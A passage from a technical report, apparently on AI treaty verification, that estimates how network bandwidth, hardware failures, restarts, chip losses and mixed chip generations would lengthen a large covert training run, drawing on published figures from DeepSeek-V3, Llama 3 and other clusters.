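| Activations and error signals between stages | Between servers | 5 GB | 0.1 seconds |
| Gradients between copies | Between servers | 20 GB | 0.4 seconds |

The partial results would take 5.5 seconds on the slower network between servers, which is why they stay inside.

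Each chip holds 5 billion parameters, whose gradients take up 10 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the all-reduce moves twice that amount. Each copy of the model processes about 59 texts of 4,096 tokens per step. If each text is one micro-batch, a chip spends 0.3 seconds on it, and the gradient transfer can overlap with only those 0.3 seconds of computation. The table assumes that the transfer of activations overlaps completely with computation and that only the network between servers gets slower.

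| Bandwidth between servers, per chip | Gradient exchange | Exposed time | Step | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (50 GB/s) | 0.4 s | 0.1 s | 18.3 s | 147 days |
| One quarter (12.5 GB/s) | 1.6 s | 1.3 s | 19.5 s | 157 days |
| One tenth (5 GB/s) | 4.0 s | 3.7 s | 21.9 s | 176 days |

If the software overlapped none of the traffic between servers with computation, the runs would take 150, 162 and 186 days. Utilization measured on a real cluster already includes the wait at full bandwidth, so a slow network adds only the difference between rows, about 10 days at a quarter of the bandwidth and 29 days at a tenth.

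These delays are small because the batch is large. The gradients are the same size whatever the batch size, so a smaller batch means exchanging the same amount of data more often. With 15 million tokens per batch, slightly fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the computation in each step would take 4.6 seconds. At a tenth of the bandwidth, the exposed 3.7 seconds would lengthen the run to about 265 days, not counting the extra idle time in the pipeline.

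Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the links outside small groups of chips. In this example, with the large batch, even cutting those links to a hundredth of their normal bandwidth would lengthen the run only to about 465 days. Inspectors would need a much stricter limit to make such a run impractical.

### DeepSeek-V3 on chips with reduced links

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links inside the server to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that this cut the combined bandwidth in both directions from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The network between servers kept its full speed, and each chip had its own 400-gigabit adapter.

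In the dense example, the same reduction would raise the time for exchanging partial results from 0.6 to 1.4 seconds per step. If the software overlapped none of this with computation, the run would take about six days longer. DeepSeek avoided the problem by not splitting layers this way during training. It used a 16-stage pipeline and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers.

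This arrangement moved the load to the network between servers. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, which could be in eight different servers. DeepSeek trained the model to choose experts in no more than four servers, which halved the maximum number of transfers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and links inside the server then forward it to the right chips. The software also halves the size of the tokens it sends to the experts by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, but the results come back in 16-bit.

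Communication initially took about as long as computation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek addressed this with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. It pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so the chips can calculate for one while exchanging data for the other. According to the report, this can completely hide the time spent on expert and pipeline traffic.

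Hiding the communication still took up 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, leaving 15 percent fewer for arithmetic. If every calculation slowed in proportion, the arithmetic would take 18 percent longer. DualPipe also keeps two copies of the parameters in memory. The engineers had to write low-level code for this particular cluster, so a less experienced team might not get the same result.

Zhao and colleagues measured 19.9 seconds per step on the 2,048 chips, including about 2 seconds of idle time in the pipeline. They put utilization at 38.9 percent of the 16-bit peak. This agrees with the 35 percent calculated earlier from chip-hours, after allowing for the fact that DeepSeek counts about an eighth more operations per token than the rule of 6 gives.

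At the measured speed, training on all 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, almost exactly the time implied by DeepSeek's chip-hours. That leaves no extra time for stoppages or for the smaller batches at the start of training. DeepSeek may have calculated the chip-hours from this speed or left out downtime, so the calendar time could have been longer.

The published design allows a rough estimate of how much time the run saved by overlapping communication with computation. Each token is a list of 7,168 numbers. Sending it to four servers in 8-bit format and returning the results in 16-bit moves about 86 kilobytes per layer. If the backward pass moves the same amount, the 58 layers with experts need about 10 megabytes per token. At the 40 gigabytes per second that DeepSeek gets from each adapter in practice, this traffic would take 7.7 seconds per step. Without overlap, the run would have taken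 about 75 days, or 92 if communication took as long as computation.

A slower network would affect this design much more than the dense model. At a quarter of the bandwidth, each chip could exchange data for only about 1,000 tokens per second, compared with the 1,540 it processed, so the run would take 1.5 times as long. At a tenth of the bandwidth, it would take 3.8 times as long. If the reference case had the same traffic for each unit of computation, it would take about 225 days at a quarter of the bandwidth and 560 days at a tenth. DeepSeek's one-to-one ratio implies a larger slowdown, about threefold at a quarter of the bandwidth.

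A verifier can't count on the larger delay, because a party with a poor network could choose a dense model or keep each token's experts in fewer servers. Either choice might raise the computation needed for a given capability. Newer hardware also eases the bottleneck. Nvidia's GB200 systems connect 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, so all 64 chips that hold a layer's experts in DeepSeek's arrangement would fit in one system.

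### Ethernet and congestion

DeepSeek used InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. The main alternative is RoCE, which adapts ordinary Ethernet so that chips can write directly into each other's memory. Both can run at 400 gigabits per second. Zhao and colleagues measured a delay of 3.7 microseconds on InfiniBand and 5.6 on RoCE for a tiny message between distant servers. An exchange around a ring of 250 chips takes 498 rounds, so RoCE's longer delay adds about a thousandth of a second to an exchange that lasts 0.4 seconds.

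Congestion can lengthen a run by much more. *Falcon* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 27 training jobs from July 2024, each using 512 to 1,024 chips in a shared RoCE cluster of more than 10,000. Of these, 16 had periods of slow running, caused by network congestion alone in 13 jobs and by congestion combined with slow chips in the other three. The average delay was 34.6 percent, and a fifth of the jobs took more than 50 percent longer than they should have.

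It is not clear whether that average covers all 27 jobs or only the 16 with problems. If it covers only the 16, the average over all 27 would be about 20 percent. The reference run would take 197 days under the first reading and 176 days under the second.

Smaller tests also suggest that the network slows training. Wu and colleagues submitted identical short jobs across the cluster. Slow periods affected six of 392 jobs on a single server, but 43 of 107 jobs on four servers, where the average delay was 15 percent. In one test, training slowed from 0.57 to 0.31 steps per second, and the researchers found other jobs using the same link.

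A government running a secret project on its own chips would not share them with other users. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined 3,079 jobs on a dedicated cluster and found no slowdowns from competition for resources. Dedicated clusters can still be slow for other reasons. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a ByteDance finding that slow components made 42.5 percent of training jobs at least 10 percent slower.

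A single job can also congest its own network. Zhao and colleagues found that RoCE's default routing often sends several large transfers over the same link while other links are idle. Adaptive routing, which spreads data over several paths, performed much better. Software can also recover some of the lost speed during a run. Wu and colleagues deliberately slowed parts of a 256-chip job in *GREYHOUND* (2025), a later version of their study, and their software made the slowed job 1.58 times as fast by rearranging the work. A detection window that allowed for a 35 percent delay on every Ethernet cluster would therefore be too long for an owner with a dedicated cluster and competent network engineers.

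### The limit on spreading a run over more chips

A developer who wants to finish a larger run in the same time needs more chips, and each chip then gets a smaller share of the batch or the model. Eventually, moving the data takes longer than calculating with it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a three-month run can get before this begins. Their program tries every way of dividing a model among the chips and picks the fastest. On H100s, utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain when the run reaches about 2e28 FLOP. A run of that size would require roughly 6 million H100s at 40 percent utilization. Across the chips they modelled, the threshold was between 1e27 and 1e29 FLOP.

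The number of chips that can work efficiently is proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters, divided by the number of layers. Chips can share the texts in a batch and the parameters in a layer, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. The model assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, so computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. In a given time, computation also grows in proportion to the number of chips. Combining these relationships gives:

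largest efficient run ∝ (batch size × duration / layers)²

Doubling the useful batch size would therefore allow a run four times as large. Because of this squared relationship, modest errors in the assumptions can change the limit greatly, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their simplified formula accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Their model also leaves out failures, so real clusters could lose efficiency sooner.

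No number of chips could finish a run larger than about 2e31 FLOP in three months. Each matrix multiplication and the message that follows it together take at least 9 microseconds. A 100-layer model needs four of these per layer, one after another, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At 4 million tokens per step, three months is enough for at most about 9e15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2e31 FLOP. The 18-second steps in the worked example are about 5,000 times longer than this minimum.

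Larger batches would raise both limits, but their benefit runs out once the noise in the estimate of the best change to the weights is small. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a 2018 formula by McCandlish and colleagues:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale is the batch size at which a step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times as large makes 91 percent of the maximum, so each step uses ten times the computation for 1.8 times the progress. An oversized batch therefore reduces waiting but raises the computation required in the duration formula.

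The noise scale rises as a model improves, so larger runs can use larger batches, but researchers disagree about how much larger. The main estimate of the limit, 2e28 FLOP, assumes that batch size grows with the sixth root of computation. If it grew with the cube root, as an earlier DeepSeek study found, the limit would be 3e33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* also applies another 2024 result, by Zhang and colleagues, in which the useful batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, and this puts the limit at about 3e30 FLOP. For the 42 trillion tokens of the worked example, Zhang's formula gives a batch of about 45 million tokens, somewhat below the 60 million assumed there.

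DeepSeek-V3 provides some practical support for larger batches. For most of the training run, DeepSeek used 15,360 texts of up to 4,096 tokens per step. That is about 63 million tokens, almost 16 times the 4 million in the simplified formula. Squaring that ratio would raise the limit about 250-fold for a dense model. For a mixture-of-experts model, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph divide by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 18 for V3, so the limit would rise about 14-fold, to roughly 3e29 FLOP. DeepSeek doesn't report how much extra computation the large batches required, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment comparing batch sizes.

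On any of these estimates, the limit is at least 40 times the size of the reference case. The stock of 100,000 chips could not reach it in a useful time, because a run of 2e28 FLOP would take 16 years at 40 percent utilization. A party with several million hidden chips could reach the limit, but its run would take longer than the duration formula predicts at normal utilization.

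## How much time do failures and repairs add?

The reference case sets effective training time, E, to 1, which assumes that 100,000 chips run for 146 days without stopping. In practice, a large synchronous run stops several times a day. *SPARe* (2026) explains that each update needs gradients from every copy of the model, so losing the group of chips that holds any one copy interrupts the run.

The other chips usually can't continue without the missing group, because the communication software fixes its list of members when it starts. A control program has to find a replacement machine, restart the software on every machine, reconnect the chips and load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state.

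If each chip causes r stops per hour on average, g chips cause g × r stops per hour, so the average time between stops is 1/(g × r) hours. For example, if each chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours (almost six years), a run on 16,384 chips has a failure about every three hours, and a run on 100,000 chips has one about every half hour.

### Llama 3's record

The figure of 50,000 hours comes from the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Over 54 days of the run, Meta counted 466 interruptions on up to 16,384 chips. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to configuration and data. The other 419 were unexpected, which is one every 3.1 hours, or one per roughly 50,000 chip-hours.

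| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU's main memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
| Everything else | 78 |

By these counts, faulty GPUs caused 35 percent of the unexpected stops, although Meta's table lists 30.1 percent. The rate r therefore includes unexpected stops from every cause, divided by the number of chips. Dividing by the number of chips works well for broken hardware but less well for software bugs, which don't necessarily become more common as a cluster grows.

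Meta's run spent more than 90 percent of its time on effective training, so it lost at most 130 hours in 54 days, or an average of at most 17 minutes per interruption. Automation handled nearly all interruptions, and staff had to make significant interventions only three times.

### Calculating the loss

A developer has to choose how often to save a checkpoint. Saving often takes time away from training, while saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* expresses this as:

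L = c/t + g × r × t/2

Here L is the time lost per hour of useful training, c is the training time lost to each save, and t is the interval between saves. The first term is the time lost to saving, and the second is the time spent repeating work after failures. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of progress.

Lengthening t lowers the first term and raises the second. The loss is smallest where the slope, −c/t² + g × r/2, is zero:

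best interval = √(2c / (g × r))

smallest loss = √(2c × g × r)

For Llama, Epoch assumes that each checkpoint stores three 4-byte numbers per parameter, or 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes per second, so saving a checkpoint takes 2.43 seconds (c). With 16,384 chips and one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the run has 0.33 failures per hour (g × r). The best interval between checkpoints is just under four minutes, and the smallest loss is 2.1 percent.

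That figure leaves out the time needed to restart. If R is the length of a restart, each failure costs t/2 + R:

L = c/t + g × r × (t/2 + R)

Effective training time, as a share of total time, is 1/(1 + L), where L is lost time divided by productive time. Epoch estimates that reading the checkpoint back took Meta about five minutes. Including those minutes raises L from 2.1 to 4.8 percent, and a ten-minute restart would raise it to 7.6 percent. Both of these higher values are consistent with Meta's report of more than 90 percent effective training time.

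### What changes at 100,000 chips

The 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier network example would have a 24-terabyte checkpoint, which would take 12 seconds to save at Meta's storage speed. The alternative is to keep copies in the memory of other machines. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that doing this after every training step took less than 0.9 percent of training time. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer interval, 30 minutes, as typical.

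The table applies these three methods to the reference case, with one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. It uses Epoch's fuller formula, which allows for several failures between one save and the next. Effective training time is in brackets.

| Checkpoints | One-minute restart | Ten-minute restart |
|---|---|---|
| Every 18-second step, in other machines' memory | 153 days (95%) | 197 days (74%) |
| Every 3.5 minutes, to storage | 169 days (87%) | 215 days (68%) |
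| Every 30 minutes, to storage | 261 days (56%) | 336 days (44%) |

Saving progress every 30 minutes is tolerable on Llama's cluster, where failures come every three hours. At 100,000 chips, the run would often fail before its next save and have to repeat the work done since the last one.

The reference case needs 351 million chip-hours, so it should have about 7,000 stops regardless of the number of chips. At ten minutes each, the stops add 49 days. With 500,000 chips, the computation would take only 29 days, but the stops would still add 49 days if restarts took no longer than on the smaller stock. A very large stock is therefore less dangerous than the duration formula suggests when E is 1, because failures make the run take longer.

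Restarts probably take longer on larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for each part of a restart on up to 98,000 of Meta's chips. Obtaining machines could take five minutes when the whole job was resubmitted, though standby servers largely avoided this wait. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 of them but about 200 seconds on 98,000, even with Meta's own faster software. The first training step afterwards could take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal one. Altogether, a restart took up to ten minutes. The engineers could not average out chance variation because the tests were too expensive to repeat.

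They also estimate that the time between failures on 100,000 chips is 18 minutes. If restarting takes ten of those minutes, eight remain for training, or 44 percent, and the reference case would take about 330 days. This calculation doesn't include the time spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint. Letting the other groups continue while one restarts raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

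But a failure every 18 minutes is hard to reconcile with Meta's 32,000-chip job, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and achieved 95 to 97 percent effective training time. If each server held eight chips, the same rate would interrupt a 100,000-chip run every 50 minutes, and ten-minute restarts would leave about 80 percent of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain why failures should become almost three times as frequent per chip. A verifier who assumed 44 percent effective training time could expect the run to last almost five months longer than it would at 80 percent.

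Epoch AI concludes that failures will not limit the size of training runs. If checkpoints were saved as fast as Llama's, a run would need about 70 million chips before the time between failures fell to the time it takes to save one checkpoint. The conclusion holds for checkpointing, but the calculation leaves out the time needed to restart after a failure. In Meta's measurements, restarts became a serious problem at around 100,000 chips.

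Even so, developers can shorten restarts by improving the software. In a test on 128 chips, Zhao, Wang and colleagues cut recovery from about 1,000 seconds to 29, mainly by saving less data, simplifying the connections and loading the model while the chips reconnected. The test was too small to show that a cluster of 100,000 chips could restart in a minute, but a verifier can't rule that out.

### Good and bad practice

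ByteDance's ByteRobust system achieved 97 percent effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips. Wan and colleagues designed it to remove suspect machines quickly, without first finding the exact fault. When a job hangs, every chip may be waiting for a different one, and ordinary logs can show nothing for 30 or 60 minutes. ByteRobust monitors network traffic for a drop, compares what each process is doing, and removes the whole group of machines containing the processes that behave differently from the rest. Engineers can look for the broken part later, while training continues.

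The method depends on having spare machines. ByteDance keeps enough tested spares to cover 99 percent of the simultaneous failures it expects. In tests on 16,384 chips, these spares made recovery up to 11 times faster.

Engineers also stop runs to change code or data. These manual restarts made up 17 percent of incidents in three months of ByteDance's records, which cover training jobs of all sizes. ByteRobust holds less urgent changes until the next failure, so that a single restart both applies the changes and recovers from the failure.

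An equally well-managed run on 100,000 chips would still lose more time. A loss of 3 percent of calendar time on 9,600 chips equals about 3.1 percent of productive time. If losses grow in proportion to the number of chips, they reach 32 percent of productive time at 100,000 chips. Effective training time would then fall to 76 percent of calendar time, and the reference case would take 193 days.

The usual example of bad practice is OPT-175B, a 2022 Meta model that reportedly lost more than half of its training time to failures. That figure is secondhand, and the run took place before developers had most of the tools described here, so it is not a good forecast for new runs. The same losses would stretch the reference case to more than 290 days.

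A newer and better-documented example is a South Korean project that used 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips in 2025. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days, or one per 39,000 chip-hours. That is close to Llama's rate, even though the cluster was far smaller and the chips were newer. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried the job automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted it by hand.

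On 504 chips, 17 manual recoveries of 3.3 hours each would take only about 4 percent of the 55 days. But at the same 3.3 hours each, the 7,000 stops in the reference case would add more than two and a half years. A recovery process that seems adequate to a team that has only run small clusters could therefore be far too slow for a large one.

### Wrong answers and slow chips

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results without an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. The cause can be wear or a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed. In synchronous training, one chip's wrong gradient enters the combined update and spreads to every copy of the model.

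Meta attributed six of Llama's unexpected interruptions to silent corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. At Llama's rate per chip-hour, the reference case would have about 100 events. If each set the run back by two hours, they would add eight days. If it took a day to notice each one and return to an uncorrupted checkpoint, they would add more than three months.

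The longer delay probably doesn't apply to every event, because a few bad machines can cause most of the problems. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

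ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the chips responsible for a failure. Its ByteRobust system now narrows the search by running a reduced version of the job on separate groups of machines, then dividing the machines into different groups and running it again. The faulty machine is the one in the failing group both times. Only 1.23 percent of failures in ByteDance's largest jobs required this procedure.

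Training can also tolerate some numerical errors without a restart. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults based on the H100's circuit design in 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated infrequent faults, but errors in certain parts of the chip, or in certain number formats, could ruin a run even at moderate rates. The runs averaged about an hour and a half of computation, so they are weak evidence about damage that builds up over months.

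A slow chip delays every step without stopping the run. Meta's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because higher midday temperatures made the chips lower their clock speeds. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes how a connection inside a server can also fall back to its slowest setting without reporting an error, making it almost 13 times slower.

Machines that slow training once tend to do so again. In the South Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Two of the three had repeatedly slowed training. Operators had no measurements of speed at each step, so they noticed the slowdowns only when one session ran more slowly than another.

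If the developer measured utilization during these slow periods, a verifier should leave the lost time out of E.

### A site without normal repairs

Published records come from companies with spare machines, supplier support and plenty of staff. A covert site might have none of these. Epoch's calculation suggests that few spares are needed when repairs are fast. With two server failures an hour among 100,000 chips and a day to replace each server, about 50 servers would be out of use at any time, or 0.4 percent of the stock. If replacements never arrived, spares would run out and each further loss would reduce the working stock.

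If the recovery software were good, having fewer staff would have less effect on the stops. Automation restarted Llama's training in almost every case, and people repaired the broken machines afterwards. A shortage of technicians would therefore mainly reduce the number of working chips over time. But a hidden project might be less able to test its recovery software at full scale. If restarts averaged 30 minutes instead of 10, 7,000 of them would add 146 days and double the length of the reference case.

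A newly assembled site may also have a higher failure rate than Meta's. Epoch notes that new hardware usually fails more often at first, because of manufacturing and installation faults, and that Meta's rate comes from chips that were past this period.

An underwater data center is the extreme case of a site that technicians can't reach. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed containers on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable and that the most serious obstacle was maintenance, especially of the network, because keeping a large cluster running means unplugging and reseating optical connectors, cleaning fibres and replacing failed links by hand.

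The best evidence for sealed sites is Microsoft's Project Natick, which kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years. Less than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The container was full of dry nitrogen, which prevents corrosion, and nobody was inside to knock cables loose. But the servers had no GPUs and were not training a large model together. Teague and colleagues also note that a nitrogen atmosphere would not reduce optical failures the way it reduces chip failures.

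Natick's operators couldn't repair a failed server until they raised the whole container, so they moved its work to other machines. A training run could do the same only if it had many spare chips and network routes. Teague and colleagues expect a "severe scheduling penalty" but don't give a figure. They also expect repair visits to cause repeated surface activity that satellites could detect. A site that is hard to maintain therefore either lengthens the run or gives a verifier more chances to see the repairs.

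They consider a hidden site on land more likely, partly because technicians could reach the hardware. The underwater case is therefore closer to an upper limit on the maintenance penalty than to an estimate for most covert sites.

### A stock that shrinks during the run

The effect of dead chips can be calculated if we assume a constant rate of loss. Let d be the yearly rate at which working chips are lost for good, and T₀ the length of the run, in years, if none were. The stock then declines exponentially, and the run ends when the shrinking stock has done as many chip-hours as the full stock would have done in T₀:

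(1 − e^(−dT)) / d = T₀

T = −ln(1 − d × T₀) / d

The share of chips still working at the end is 1 − d × T₀. If d × T₀ is 1 or more, the run never finishes, because the chips fail before they have done enough work.

Choosing d is hard. One interruption per 50,000 chip-hours is about 0.18 per chip per year, but most interruptions don't destroy a chip. In the South Korean cluster, ten of the 17 failures produced an Nvidia error code, and the prescribed remedy for all ten was a restart or reset, not a replacement. Without a measured rate of permanent loss, the table uses assumed values. It covers the reference case and the same computation on a tenth of the chips, and excludes the time lost to stops.

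| Permanent loss | d per year | 100,000 chips | Chips left at the end | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 146 days | 100% | 1,463 days |
| One chip for every four interruptions | 0.04 | 148 days | 98% | 1,610 days |
| One chip for every interruption | 0.18 | 152 days | 93% | 2,520 days |
| One eight-chip server for every four interruptions | 0.35 | 158 days | 86% | Never finishes |
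| One eight-chip server for every interruption | 1.40 | 215 days | 44% | Never finishes |

Assuming that whole servers are lost is realistic for a sealed site, where one broken part can leave eight chips unusable, but pessimistic on land, where technicians could move working parts between machines. The model also assumes that the owner can use every surviving chip. In the earlier example, one copy of the AI being trained needs 400 chips, so up to 399 could be left over, or 0.4 percent of the larger stock and 4 percent of the smaller one. These leftover chips can serve as spares.

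In the reference case, restarts add much more time than dead chips. If every fourth interruption destroyed a server, the lost servers would add 12 days to the run, while ten-minute restarts would add 49. Excluding the work repeated after each failure, the run would take about 207 days in total, or about 304 days with 30-minute restarts.

With a small stock, by contrast, losing chips can add far more time than restarting. On 10,000 chips, 7,000 ten-minute restarts would add only 3 percent to a four-year run, but losing one chip at every interruption would add almost three years. An owner with few chips and no way to replace them might therefore be unable to finish a run of this size.

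## What happens when the stock mixes chip generations?

The reference case assumes 100,000 identical H100s, but a hidden stock might mix several generations. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled a treaty evader who could buy any hardware and found that a mixture would not outperform a single type. The owner of a fixed stock, however, is limited to the chips already in it.

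A verifier can add up a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, but the total is a best case. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, synchronous training holds them all to the speed of the slowest. If s₁ to s_N are the useful speeds of the N chips, including utilization, the speed of the whole stock lies between two bounds:

N × slowest speed ≤ speed of the stock ≤ s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N

Splitting the work equally among the chips gives the lower bound. The stock reaches the upper bound only if each chip's share is exactly proportional to its speed.

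Suppose the owner has 50,000 H100s and 160,000 A100s. An A100's peak 16-bit speed is about 32 percent of an H100's, so the total is about 100,500 H100-equivalents, almost the same as the reference stock. The table gives the time needed to perform the reference case's 5e26 FLOP if both types reach 40 percent utilization and lose no time to failures.

| Use of the stock | Speed in H100-equivalents | Share of the total | Run |
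|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, shares proportional to speed | 100,500 | 100% | 146 days |
| All chips, equal shares | 66,200 | 66% | 221 days |
| H100s only | 50,000 | 50% | 293 days |

Giving every chip an equal share of the work makes the run 1.5 times as long as it would be if the work were divided in proportion to chip speed, and leaving out the A100s makes it twice as long. Equal shares are faster than the H100s alone only if there are more than about 2.2 A100s for each H100. With 50,000 of each, equal shares would give the speed of 31,500 H100s, so the run would finish sooner with the A100s switched off.

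An owner can limit the loss by picking the better of these two options. If r is the slower chip's speed divided by the faster one's, the better option gives at least 1/(2 − r) of the stock's total speed. For A100s and H100s this is 59 percent, so the run would take at most 1.7 times as long as estimated from H100-equivalents. The loss can be larger with three or more chip types.

The total in H100-equivalents also doesn't show how many chips can fail. If A100s failed as often as Meta's H100s, failures would stop the run about 14,700 times on the 210,000 chips, compared with 7,000 times on the reference stock. At ten minutes each, restarts would add 102 days instead of 49, even if the work were perfectly balanced.

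### Unequal batch shares

Standard training software divides the work equally by default. According to *HexiScale* (2024), Nvidia's widely used Megatron software can only divide it symmetrically, so stronger chips get no more work than weaker ones. Some mixtures of chips can't be divided symmetrically without leaving some out. In two of the test clusters in *HARP* (2025), requiring symmetry would have left only 6 of the 12 chips usable.

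One remedy is to put separate copies of the model on each type of chip and give the faster copies more text. The 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier network example takes 400 chips per copy, so this stock would hold 125 copies on H100s and 400 on A100s. A batch of 60 million tokens contains about 14,600 texts, or 28 per copy if divided equally. For all the copies to finish together, each H100 copy should get about 58 texts and each A100 copy about 18. Because the software assigns whole texts, the best available split takes about 3 percent longer than a perfect one. The 3 percent figure leaves out idle time in the pipeline.

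Giving faster chips a larger share of the texts doesn't have to change what the model learns. The software adds up the gradients from all the texts and divides by the total number of texts, so each text counts equally, whichever chip processed it.

In *ETH*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system around this method and tested it on up to 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips, mixing versions of the 910B. They point out that large batches allow fine adjustments. DeepSeek-V3's batch, for example, had more than 250 times as many texts as the model has layers. In their comparison, the slowest chip took only 1.09 to 1.17 times as long as the fastest, even when the chips' memory sizes were badly matched to their speeds.

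The copies of the model still have to combine their gradients. *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (2025) explains that if the two types of chip divide a layer differently, the pieces don't line up and the software has to rearrange them. Yu and colleagues' method for doing this was 1.4 to 2.7 times as fast as two simpler ones, though their system spent slightly more time on communication than competing systems.

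Keeping each chip type in its own pipelines may be enough. Yu and colleagues compared this plan with their full search for the best arrangement, using mixtures of A100s and gaming chips. The simple plan was just as fast for two of five models, but the search made training 17 to 36 percent faster for the other three.

### Different layers for different chips

The other main remedy is to build a pipeline from several types of chip and give the faster ones more layers. Chips of different types then only pass activations and error signals to each other, which is much simpler than combining gradients. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) therefore used only one type of chip within each pipeline stage in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the Nvidia chips took 17 layers and the AMD chips took 15.

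In an earlier test, Xu, Huang and colleagues (*HETHUB*, 2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 AMD chips and 640 slower accelerators from an unnamed maker. Giving the AMD chips more of the model's layers cut each step from 507 to 412 milliseconds.

Layers are a coarse unit, however. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a 40-layer model on eight stages has five layers per stage, so moving one layer changes a stage's load by 20 percent. *Zorse* (2025) notes that keeping each stage to a single type of chip can also require more stages, which adds idle time.

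Memory can be a bigger problem. A chip that takes more layers has to store more weights, and faster chips don't always have more memory. The 910B2 is about 1.2 times as fast as the 910B3 but has the same 64 gigabytes. When Yu and colleagues balanced these two chips by layers, the slowest chip took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, and up to 32 percent of the computing power sat idle. Poor balancing can therefore waste more computing power than no balancing. Based on the chips' rated speeds, giving each the same number of layers would have wasted only 9 percent.

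The same problem would affect the example stock. The A100 and H100 both come with 80 gigabytes of memory, but an H100 would have to hold about three times as many layers as an A100. Unequal batch shares suit this pair better, because each copy of the model can have the same layout on either type of chip.

### Other obstacles to reaching the sum

Memory also affects how fast a type of chip trains on its own. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured four unnamed types on a 100-billion-parameter model, using 256 chips of each. One type had a peak speed 1.5 to 2 times that of an A100, the highest of the four, and would have ranked first in a count of H100-equivalents. It processed 99.5 tokens per second per chip, while two types with peaks below an A100's processed 137 and 144. The highest-peak type had only 32 gigabytes of memory, so the software had to move data out to the server's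 main memory and split layers among more chips.

The number format can also widen the speed gap between chip generations. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes mixed 8-bit and 16-bit training as an advance of the H100's generation, which the older A100 lacks. If 8-bit arithmetic made the H100s a third faster, they could finish the example run alone in 219 days, about as quickly as the whole stock with equal shares in 16-bit. If the A100s also took a proportional share in 16-bit, the run would last 125 days. The stock could therefore train faster than the sum of its 16-bit speeds, but the owner would have to check that the model trained well when some chips rounded numbers more coarsely than others.

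Mixing chips from different makers adds a software problem, because each maker supplies its own programs for calculation and communication, and these don't normally work together. Hu and colleagues found that the AMD and Nvidia communication libraries looked similar to a programmer, but training often hung until the engineers had done extensive debugging. Mixing A100s with H100s avoids this problem because both use Nvidia's software.

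Links between different types of chips may also be slower. In Xu and colleagues' cluster, chips of the same type communicated at 200 gigabits per second and chips of different types at 25. Software that can't send data directly from one maker's chip to another's has to copy it through the servers' main memory. In Tang and colleagues' test on 1,408 chips, this copying made each step 10 percent longer.

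Finally, different chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and each maker chooses its own order. Xu and colleagues listed this as a challenge in 2024 but did not solve it.

### Experiments on mixed chips

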